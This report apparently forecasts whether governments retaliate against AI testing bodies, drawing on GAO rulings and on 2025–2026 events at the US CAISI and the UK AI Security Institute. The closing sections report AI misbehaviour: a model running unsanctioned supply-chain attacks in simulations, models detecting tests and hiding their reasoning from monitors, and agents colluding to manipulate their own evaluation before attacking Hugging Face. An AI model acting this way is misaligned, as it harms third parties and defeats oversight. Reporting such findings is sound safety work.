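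*GAO's role in appropriations oversight* (Pasachoff, Schulman and Superable, 2025) covers 126 Government Accountability Office (GAO) rulings on the executive branch's conduct between January 2013 and January 2025. GAO found that agencies had broken the law in 49 of them: 17 about the Obama administration, 30 about Trump's and two about Biden's. Another six rulings were mixed, bringing the number of unwelcome findings to 55. No president or Congress removed GAO's head during those twelve years, and its annual budget rose from roughly $500 million to more than $800 million. The 55 rulings therefore count as cases without retaliation, at least in the form of removals or large budget cuts.

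*GAO data reveal the decline of ordinary appropriations law* (Pasachoff, Glass and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve GAO rulings on spending between Trump's return to office in January 2025 and July 2026. At least seven were unwelcome to his administration. GAO lists four violations and two mixed results among its recent impoundment rulings, and the seventh is a May 2025 decision on grants for electric vehicle charging. According to *New data on GAO's role in appropriations oversight* (Pasachoff, Schulman and Superable, 2025), the White House budget director called GAO partisan the day after that decision. The director made this charge even though the ruling had also found a violation by Biden's administration.

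A month later, a House subcommittee voted to cut GAO's budget by 49%, from $811.9 million to $415 million. Democrats on the panel attributed the cut to White House anger about GAO's investigations (MeriTalk's *House Panel Votes to Slash GAO Budget, Democrats Cry Foul*). In April 2026, the subcommittee approved a $200 million cut for the following year and limits on GAO's power to sue the executive branch, according to *Weakening GAO Harms Taxpayers and Decreases Accountability* (2026), a letter from POGO opposing both measures.

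Congress did not enact the first cut. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, reported that a Senate draft would give GAO $860 million for 2027, nearly 6% more than in 2026. That implies a 2026 budget of about $812 million, the same as the year before. The 2027 figure was still undecided in mid-November. GAO has continued to rule against President Trump, most recently in September over more than $800 million in spending he wanted to cancel (Freking, 2026, *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*).

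It is reasonable to assume an even chance that the rulings caused the proposed cuts. GAO had told Congress in April 2025 that it had 39 investigations open, so the House may instead have been trying to prevent future findings. First Branch Forecast's *House Republicans Advance Plan to Halve GAO's Funding* notes that Republicans had also tried to cut GAO in 2011.

The two periods contain 62 unwelcome rulings (55 + 7), but many concerned trivial matters, such as whether an agency could buy bottled water. Pasachoff and colleagues placed 25% of the 126 earlier rulings in their most politically important category. If the same share applies to the 55 unwelcome ones, about 14 were prominent. Adding all seven recent rulings brings the total to about 21.

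| Outcome counted | Calculation | Rate per ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Completed reprisal after any unwelcome ruling | (0 + 1) ÷ (62 + 2) | 2% |
| Completed reprisal after a prominent ruling | (0 + 1) ÷ (21 + 2) | 4% |
| Proposed budget cut after a prominent ruling, if rulings caused half of the proposals | 3.5 ÷ 21 | 17% |
| Proposed budget cut after a prominent ruling, if rulings caused all of them | 7 ÷ 21 | 33% |

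The first two calculations use Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case with a reprisal and one without, so that a count of zero does not produce a forecast of zero. A rough base rate for reprisals after a prominent unwelcome finding is 10%, about midway between the 4% for completed reprisals and the 17% for proposed ones, with a plausible range of 2% to 33%.

This average combines two periods, and the difference between them is the biggest in the data. No prominent ruling in the first period led to proposed cuts, but all seven in the second may have. Those seven were all part of a single dispute about presidential power, so they are closer to one observation than to seven. For AI testing, a testing body's relations with the government may therefore matter more than the number of unwelcome findings it produces.

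GAO also differs from AI testing bodies in two ways that have opposite effects on the risk of retaliation. Its head serves a fixed 15-year term, and only Congress can remove that person, so reprisals should be carried out more often against bodies without such protection. But GAO's unwelcome rulings are findings that the government broke the law, and few AI test results would cause as much offense.

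A twelve-month count also misses reprisals that take longer than a year. In 2021 GAO cleared Biden's administration of illegally withholding money for a border wall, and senior Republicans accused GAO of applying different rules to each party. They were in opposition and could do little. Pasachoff and colleagues trace part of the party's present distrust of GAO to that ruling, which suggests that a finding in one government's favor can lead the next government to resent the agency that made it.

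Refusing to cooperate takes less effort than cutting a budget and is easier to overlook. Agencies declined to give GAO information in only three of the 126 earlier cases, all under Trump's first administration. In June 2025, GAO issued two rulings in one week. In one case the agency withheld some information, and in the other it did not reply. AI testing bodies are more exposed to this tactic than GAO because companies give them models voluntarily.

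### How often governments abolish agencies

Abolition is the most severe reprisal and the one with the best statistics. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) traced 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 had ended by the end of that period. The article gives this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Across Lewis's 6,550 yearly observations, an average agency had about a 3.8% chance of ending in any given year (251 ÷ 6,550).

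An agency's risk of being ended was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, and more than tripled when control of the whole government passed from one party to the other. Agencies Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those the executive set up.

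By these measures the US centre is fairly exposed, since no statute establishes it and it began under a president of the other party. Its position should improve in January 2027, when Democrats take power in Congress. But Lewis left out research institutions, advisory bodies and offices too small for the government's official manual, so the percentages may not apply to a small testing centre. Lewis also did not count a name change alone as an ending.

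Few of these terminations were retaliation for a finding, though Lewis mentions one that may have been partly that. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics had angered members of Congress with its predictions of cotton prices, and Southern conservatives with a survey that touched on race in Mississippi. Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and moved its work to two other offices. But a powerful farmers' group had long opposed the bureau, so its findings were not the only grievance.

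*Political Learning from Rare Events*, which uses data on agencies from the same period, argues that politicians abolish an agency only after learning what it does, so its risk of abolition does not simply fall with age. An AI testing body could become more vulnerable as its work becomes better known.

British evidence differs on the role of parties. O'Leary (2015) studied the coalition government's 2010 plan to reduce the number of public bodies and found that a change of party in power was not a significant factor. Advisory bodies were five times more likely than other types to be on the list for abolition or merger. The UK institute is not an advisory body of that kind, because it is part of a department and does its own laboratory work, but its lack of formal powers makes it more like an advisory body than a regulator.

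### Features that recur before a reprisal

Six features recur in the famous cases and the GAO dispute. How much they should count in a forecast depends on how closely AI testing resembles the settings where they appeared.

| Feature | Where it appeared | How far it carries over to AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| The finding contradicts a leader's own public claim | Krebs, the intelligence council, the labour statistics bureau | Strongly, if the leader has made a claim that a test can check |
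| An organised group loses money or standing | AHCPR, CDC | Strongly, because a few rich companies make most of the leading models |
| The body's head is easy to remove | Krebs, Nutt, the intelligence council, the labour statistics bureau | Strongly in the US; less so in Britain, where ministers do not normally dismiss civil servants themselves |
| People in power already distrust the body | AHCPR, GAO | Partly, because both testing bodies have had support from more than one party |
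| The finding fits into one plain sentence | Krebs, Nutt, the labour statistics bureau | Partly, because most results are technical until a journalist or rival simplifies them |
| Officials can portray the expert as a campaigner or partisan | Nutt, CDC, the intelligence council | Partly, because testers seldom recommend policy, though their previous employers may invite suspicion |

AI companies are better placed to protest than the back surgeons were. They see test results before the public does and can complain to ministers while a report is still a draft. But they also have a reason not to complain, because testers find faults that companies would rather fix before launch.

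Contradicting a leader is not enough to provoke retaliation. In January 2020, shortly before Trump's first impeachment trial, GAO ruled that the White House had illegally withheld military aid to Ukraine, the conduct at the centre of the trial. GAO's head kept the job and the agency's budget grew. Ten months later, Trump dismissed Krebs over a statement about the election. Both findings contradicted Trump on a matter that was very important to him personally, but he had the power to remove only one of the two officials. The comparison is imperfect because Krebs had also spoken during a dispute that Trump was still trying to win.

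Ease of removal also helps to explain the labour statistics case and the dismissal of the Register of Copyrights in May 2025. An acting or interim head is especially easy to remove, because a leader can end the arrangement without having to justify a dismissal. Both AI testing bodies had acting or interim heads in late 2026. Civil service rules and the risk of political damage, as in the Nutt affair, give the UK institute's interim director some protection. The US centre's acting director also runs NIST, so a president could replace the head of the centre without changing who runs NIST.

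## Judging what happened to the US centre in 2025 and 2026

Between February 2025 and October 2026, the Trump administration took or reportedly planned eight actions that could have hurt the US centre. The centre lost two directors in three months, stopped most of its public reporting and faced a plan to put senior staff under the White House. No public evidence links any of these actions to a specific finding. A director's past employer, policy changes, agency rivalry and security fears explain them better, although it is still unclear why most public reporting stopped and why the second director left.

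### Feared staff cuts and a new name

In February 2025, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of the roughly 3,400 employees at NIST, the centre's parent agency. Meyer (2025) warned in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that this could end what was then the AI Safety Institute. The cuts would reportedly target probationary workers, who are typically in their first year at a federal agency. The institute and the NIST office that funded semiconductor factories were both so new that most of their staff were on probation.

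NIST and the Commerce Department gave Meyer no comment. The administration was applying the same rule in many agencies, so the institute's staff would have been at risk whatever their tests had found. Three weeks earlier, at his confirmation hearing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had praised NIST's understanding of AI and called it an "essential hub of knowledge". Nobody has pointed to a finding that prompted the feared cuts, so they fail the first part of the test for retaliation, and the institute also survived.

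Lutnick announced the centre's new name, CAISI, on 3 June 2025, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* kept the centre inside NIST and directed it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre would also examine foreign systems for hidden backdoors and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which is lobbying and hard to reconcile with neutral testing.

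Outside observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece that Harvard's Kennedy School republished in part, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the institute's core mission was continuing under a new name (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The centre's later work supports Carson more than Carvao. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that people had expected the centre to turn from safety to acceleration, but it kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

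Both readings treat the renaming as a policy choice. Lutnick objected to a whole approach to AI rather than to a test result, and the new task list left out social harms such as discrimination without citing any study of them. The renaming may therefore count as a mild narrowing of remit, but not as retaliation. There is even less reason to suspect retaliation in the second renaming, in autumn 2026. It followed Trump's order that the whole executive branch say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*.

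### The director who lasted four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said, without giving a reason, that the department had decided to move in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

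According to MeriTalk's summary of Washington Post reporting, the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell's sources said that Burns was still completing his induction when the department picked Fall, whereas ABC News described a director who was "hired and then fired within days". The accounts also differ on whether the White House or the department made the decision. Burns's work for Anthropic remains the likely motive despite these differences, because the company was already in open conflict with the government.

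The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traced that conflict back to 2025. That autumn David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "fearmongering". Around the same time, Anthropic displeased the White House by objecting to some government uses of its models, including surveillance. The company later refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk. All of this happened before Burns's appointment.

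Burns's removal clearly harmed the centre, but a new director could not produce a finding in four days. If an older finding had annoyed the White House, removing a newcomer who had no part in it would have been a strange response. The timing also fits the reported motive, because the White House apparently acted as soon as it noticed where Burns had worked.

The new director did not cut back on testing either. On 5 May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. If the White House had wanted to punish the centre for its tests, it would hardly have let the centre sign up three more companies within two weeks.

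### The deleted web page

Days later, the announcement disappeared from NIST's website. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that managers told the centre's staff to take the page down but did not explain why. The article does not identify its source for this. Transformer also found that the department had given no explanation.

The Next Web described what people involved called a "knife fight" between three groups. Commerce officials had been building up civilian testing, national security officials wanted intelligence agencies to do it, and pro-industry aides opposed most regulation. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the government's cybersecurity policy from the White House, proposed a large AI evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce officials replied that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if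 intelligence agencies ran the tests. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), published the day before the agreements went online, reported that the cyber director's office had also discussed having the Pentagon lead tests of models for federal, state and local governments.

An announcement that the Commerce Department was testing most of the leading American models would have looked like part of that fight. On 21 May Trump cancelled the signing of an executive order that would have given the centre a formal mandate, because he worried that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The cancellation is consistent with a dispute over policy and control, though no source directly links that dispute to the deleted page.

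On 1 May, four days before the announcement, the centre had published an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. But the missing page was about agreements with American companies, and in late June a letter released by the Office of Senator Budd (2026) still cited the evaluation's page on NIST's website. Anyone angry about the DeepSeek result would have had more reason to delete the evaluation's page. Transformer's sources also said in July that the centre was still testing models as before, so the harm was small.

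### The executive order and the publication stop

Trump signed a different order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Its full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up a new testing system with two parts:

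- A classified benchmarking process measures how well models can carry out advanced cyber operations. It also sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify.
- A voluntary framework lets developers ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

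The order does not name the US centre. It only requires the lead agencies to consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order left the agencies' roles in benchmarking unclear. The order doesn't forbid the centre from publishing. It makes the cyber benchmarking process secret but allows the government to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

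A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop issuing public reports on AI models until the government had implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites the Journal as reporting that the instruction came amid growing concern about the misuse of advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

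Most public knowledge of the instruction comes from the anonymous sources in that one article. Just Security's *Early Edition* (2026) summarised the Journal's report the next day but did not independently confirm it. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, which supports the Journal's account.

The case for secrecy is reasonable but limited. Even a critic, Hickok (2026), accepted in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But Hickok objected that nobody outside can check the process. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. By contrast, the government publishes at least some of its criteria when it approves drugs or regulates vehicle safety.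 Hickok called the halt to publication censorship of a civilian body.

Two facts weaken the security explanation. The stop was supposed to last until the government had implemented the order, but the White House finalised the testing framework in August and the centre was still not publishing in November. The centre also published during the stop. In July, it and the UK institute released a joint preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). If publishing cyber results was the danger, that report should have been among the first to be blocked. There are innocent explanations, such as the UK institute's involvement or the fact that anyone could download and test the model. But officials may also have allowed a report about a Chinese company that they would have blocked if it had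 been about an American one.

Selective publication is still not retaliation. Security fears and the struggle over who should do the testing are enough to explain the stop. Officials had reason to be frightened without a government test, because Anthropic had announced that Mythos was dangerous and limited it to about 40 organisations. If a finding did provoke the stop, the best candidate is whatever government testers had learned about Mythos by June. If an alarming result frightened officials into silencing the centre, the finding would have caused the harm, and the act would pass the four-part test even though nobody meant to punish anyone.

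### Chris Fall's resignation

Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months in the job. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, cited two unnamed sources for the news, and the Commerce Department confirmed it to Axios' *Scoop* the same day. The resignation is therefore well established, but the reason is not. Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* reports that the department gave no further details about the circumstances.

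A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always intended to be temporary and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. This account has problems. When the department announced Fall's selection in April, its spokesman called him "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, without suggesting that the appointment was temporary. Raman had been sworn in only three weeks before the resignation. The department also expected to announce a new director within weeks, but the centre still had no permanent head in November.

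An unconvincing official reason makes it more likely that someone pushed Fall out, but it does not show that a finding was the cause. One finding deserves a closer look. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, then lifted them about two weeks later. Anthropic said at the time that researchers from the centre had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Fall's staff had apparently helped a company that much of the administration disliked, in its dispute with Fall's own department.

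This comes closer to passing the four-part test than anything else in the centre's recent history. There was a specific finding, although the public description of it comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making it flattering. Commerce officials very probably knew of the finding, and losing a director harmed the centre. The weak point is the claim that the finding caused that loss. The department lifted the controls, which is consistent with accepting the finding. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, so the finding suited two of the most powerful people involved. Transformer also judged that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome. If so, Anthropic's opponents had little reason to blame Fall.

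If someone did force Fall out, infighting is a more likely explanation. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Cairncross and Bessent were clashing over the response to advanced AI, while Lutnick had just regained influence. Two other officials, Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House adviser on AI, and Thomas Lind, the head of policy in Cairncross's office, planned to leave that summer. Lind's former deputy had already left, and an industry official told Politico that others wanted to leave because of low morale. None of these people ran model tests, so findings from the centre are unlikely to explain their departures, and Fall may have left for similar reasons.

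Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported the resignation alongside a renewed debate over whether to restrict Chinese models. Beijing-based Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 three days earlier. If Raman really had been looking at candidates for weeks, the search for a replacement began before Kimi K3 came out, so no test of that model can have been the cause.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, later wrote in a letter that public reporting showed the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. But earlier in the same letter he wrote that Fall had resigned, and Axios, CyberScoop and the Daily Signal also reported a resignation. Fall may have been ousted, but Khanna's letter is not enough evidence to conclude that.

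### The framework nobody outside could read

The executive order's voluntary testing framework was due by 1 August. The White House finalised it that month but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News. This secrecy follows fairly naturally from the order, which covers models that pass a threshold set through a classified process.

Keeping the framework secret mainly harms the public and any company that hasn't seen it. It doesn't obviously hurt the centre, which Transformer reported in July would play a "crucial" part in the voluntary standards. No known finding prompted the decision to keep it secret. The secrecy makes the halt in publication harder to judge, because outsiders can't see whether the framework lets the centre publish again.

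### White House control of the centre

Under the October plan, three senior officials would transfer and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. The Information, whose report Reuters relayed, cited one White House official on the coordination problems and one Commerce official on Lutnick's earlier invitation to co-manage the centre. Both officials were describing a dispute that involved their own side. The informal reporting arrangement that ABC News described in November sounds looser than a transfer, so the administration may have scaled the plan down or carried out only part of it.

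The most recent known finding before October was the July assessment of Kimi K3. Lutnick's invitation dates from about April, so the White House became involved in running the centre well before that assessment, and also before the publication stop and Fall's departure. The October plan continued that involvement. It could still bypass the centre's acting director, which would count as harm, but rivalry between departments explains the plan better than any test result does.

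People who follow the centre disagree about whether the change would harm it. Critics told ABC News that the White House might politicise decisions on everything from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and that officials could alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said the hope was to have "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" set policy. Others argued that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

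Both sides have some evidence. Cairncross, one of the two proposed supervisors, was reportedly among the officials who ordered the publication stop, so the critics are worried about something that has already happened once. The optimists can point out that the centre had little say in the June decisions about Anthropic while it answered to the Commerce Department, and Johnson wrote in July that the White House had since raised the importance of its work. The optimists' case is weakest on money, because the administration had already asked for more than twice the centre's current budget while the centre was under Commerce, and Congress decides how much it gets wherever its staff report.

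The centre will most likely end up with more influence in private but less freedom to speak publicly. Unwelcome findings would then reach powerful officials sooner, and those officials could retaliate without going through the commerce secretary. But they could also stop a finding from being published, which would leave them less to retaliate against.

### The centre's defenders

The centre had allies in both parties. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, sent a polite letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June asking them to let the centre continue its work and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. The request left the administration plenty of room to refuse. Budd argued that published findings help researchers outside government, and that public evaluations of DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He supported the NSA's new role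 and wanted it to work alongside the centre.

Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, was much blunter. In a letter of 13 August, he asked Lutnick to give, by 1 September, the "specific justifications" for removing the two directors, taking down the documents on testing agreements and blocking the reports. He also complained that the centre no longer published results on propaganda in Chinese models, although it was supposed to evaluate them for this and publish the results as appropriate under Trump's own AI Action Plan.

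OpenAI called on the government to strengthen the centre about a week before news of the publication stop broke, and it asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The back surgeons did the opposite to the health research agency in the 1990s. An AI company can gain from a respected federal tester, for example by citing its results to customers, as long as the tests remain voluntary.

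None of these defenders is known to have claimed that a finding provoked the administration. In their letters, Budd discussed the order and national security, and Khanna mentioned hostility to Burns's former employer. As an opposition politician writing an angry letter, Khanna had good reason to mention any rumour that a finding had been suppressed or punished, so the fact that he didn't is modest evidence against retaliation.

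The White House has said little in reply. When the Associated Press asked about the centre in November, it did not answer the specific questions or explain why the centre had stopped publishing. Its statement said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, had commissioned a report on risks from his science advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership.

### How much suspicion should remain

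When officials do not explain their actions and most sources are anonymous, a lack of public evidence that a finding caused an act is only weak evidence that none did. The percentages below are rough judgements of the chance that a particular finding caused each act, allowing for what may still be secret.

| Act | Quality of the sourcing | Nearest possible finding | Chance that a finding caused it |
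|---|---|---|---|
| Feared staff cuts, February 2025 | Press reports of a plan; no official comment | None identified | 1% |
| Renaming, June 2025 | Official statement | None identified | 2% |
| Burns's removal, April 2026 | Official statement without a reason; press reports of the motive | None under Burns | 2% |
| Deleted web page, May 2026 | Missing page; unattributed account of the instruction | DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation | 5% |
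| Publication stop, June 2026 | One newspaper's anonymous sources; later silence | Any government tests of Mythos | 10% |
| Fall's resignation, July 2026 | Official confirmation; doubtful reason | Tests of Anthropic's safeguards | 10% |
| Undisclosed framework, August 2026 | Press report | None identified | 2% |
| Plan to move officials, October 2026 | Second-hand report from two anonymous officials | Kimi K3 assessment | 5% |

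A fair estimate of the chance that at least one of the eight acts was retaliation is about 25%. It would be about 32% if the acts were independent, but the same few officials were behind several of them, and if they did not retaliate in one case, they probably did not in the others. A leaked email or testimony from Fall could quickly change this estimate.

The history also gives a base rate for the loose forecast question, which counts adverse acts regardless of motive. If one finding had come out on each day from 1 January to 5 December 2025, about 68% of them would have been followed within twelve months by the government removing the centre's director or banning the centre from publishing. The figure falls to about 53% if Burns does not count as a director because he had barely started. Both figures are well above the 30% in the earlier illustration.

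On 30 September 2025 the centre published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, which reported shortcomings and risks in a Chinese rival's models. The administration's own plan had asked for this work, so the administration had good reason to welcome it. Less than seven months later Burns was out, and the publication stop followed in June. The loose question would still count the evaluation as a finding followed by an adverse act.

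## Judging what happened to the UK institute in 2025 and 2026

British ministers renamed the UK institute and narrowed its remit in February 2025. Nothing suggests that a finding provoked the change of remit. Ministers have since given the institute more money and influence, even though it has published a series of alarming results. Its most serious setback came in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies not to give it new models before release.

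### The February 2025 renaming

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the name better reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from" and gave it a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. He also wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech."

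Kyle nevertheless said the institute's work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security". Hogarth was right about the emphasis, but the institute had also worked on social harms. When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak set it up in 2023, he included "social harms like bias and misinformation" among the risks it would explore. Meyer (2025) adds in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute had invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services.

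Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI's effects on society, objected that the government was not addressing harms it had promised to tackle through its own institute. He said it was unclear whether anyone else would take over the work. In his letter, Kyle partly answered this by citing the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a government scheme that supports new ways of reducing bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI responsibly. As Kyle described them, neither involved testing the leading models for bias.

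The change was narrower than some people feared. Kyle told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" (Parallel Parliament, 2025), although Meyer thought the AI Security Institute no longer appeared to be studying whether AI might escape human control. The institute also continued some social research, and in June 2026 it released a test of whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask.

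### Whether a finding on bias came first

The renaming fails the first part of the four-part test, because nobody has identified a result on bias from the institute before February 2025 that ministers disliked. The nearest candidate is a report that Birtwistle mentioned to Meyer, saying that "one of its central findings" was that AI systems can amplify social and political biases. Meyer does not name the report, but it was probably the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which reviews existing research and is not a test result. Kyle cited that report with approval in the same letter that excluded bias, so he was probably not punishing anyone for it.

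Changes in policy explain the decision better. In the same week, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. Meyer saw the new remit as part of a British effort to align with President Trump, whose administration was hostile to diversity programmes and wary of regulation. *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (Nevett and Kleinman, BBC, 2025) reports that in July 2025 Kyle also told the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, to refocus on defence and security. If he was steering several bodies towards security, there is less reason to think he was reacting to a test result.

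The exclusion of bias was therefore remit narrowing, and there is about a 2% chance that a finding caused it. Any harm to the institute was mild, because it gained a new team and the subject it lost had never been its main focus.

### Alarming results that ministers accepted

In April 2026 the institute found that Anthropic's Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Kendall, the technology secretary, and Jarvis, the security minister, quoted the result in an open letter to business leaders, according to the law firm Wiggin. They urged companies to treat cybersecurity as an essential part of running a modern business.

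The AI Security Institute published a harsher result in September. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's model was instructed only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. It sometimes went further and carried out a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that other people depend on. It created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Constantin (2026) put the rate in a headline, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. Two earlier OpenAI models made such attacks less often. The attacks were simulated, and the testers had switched off the filters designed to block them, so the figure overstates what ordinary users would see.

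The institute published that result on 28 September, four days after news broke that the White House wanted to restrict its access to American models. If it had been afraid of offending OpenAI or Washington, it could easily have waited. On 23 October the government promised the institute another £120 million, almost twice its annual funding. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the government said Britain would gain economically from AI only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and AI-enabled threats.

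The institute continued to publish in December. On 1 December its cyber team released *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which tested both models on a mock company network with no planted weakness. Both solved the exercise, the institute's hardest of this kind so far. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, also from December, the institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. Supervisors rely on that reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and the institute found that other methods could not yet fully replace it. It is too early to say how ministers will respond to either report.

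The institute's leaders have prospered too. Jade Leung became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025, six months after the renaming (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*). In September 2026 the government made her the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, 2026, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*). By then Henry de Zoete was director, so the institute no longer had an interim head, whom ministers could have replaced more easily.

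The UK record shows a much lower rate of adverse acts than the American one. Assuming one imaginary finding a day in 2025, the calculation that gave about 68% for the US centre gives 0% for the UK institute, if its change of director was routine. Counting the removal of bias from its remit as an adverse act raises the figure to 13%, because only findings from the first 44 days of 2025 came before the renaming. But the UK record covers only two years and includes no finding that seriously embarrassed the government itself.

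### The letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham

In the letter of 29 November 2026, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, told Burnham that AI companies were using their models to build the next ones. They said recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, had come "a lot closer in recent months". *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they knew of no method that could ensure a model "consistently acts as its developers intend". Their main conclusion was that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they were highly uncertain.

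The letter supported this with figures from the companies and from the institute's own tests. The German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (ai-monitor, 2026) summarises most of them, and *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) covers those on cyberattacks.

| Subject | Figures in the letter | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour at OpenAI | Each researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of AI work per working day, up from half a day at the start of 2026 | ai-monitor |
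| Research led by AI at Anthropic | 26% in August, up from under 1% in February | Faisal |
| Human checks at Anthropic | People read about 50 of roughly 100,000 records that an automated monitor had flagged | ai-monitor |
| GPT-6.2 Astra under test | It suspected a test in 85% of runs | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor of another model | It missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could see the other model's reasoning | ai-monitor |
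| Length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone | It had been doubling every eight months; by February it was doubling in under five | Woollacott |

The directors also described a July incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another, coordinated for five days to manipulate their own evaluation. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

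Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) set out a larger role for the institute. The institute would publish proposals for international standards, and Burnham would make its expertise available to other countries. He planned to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

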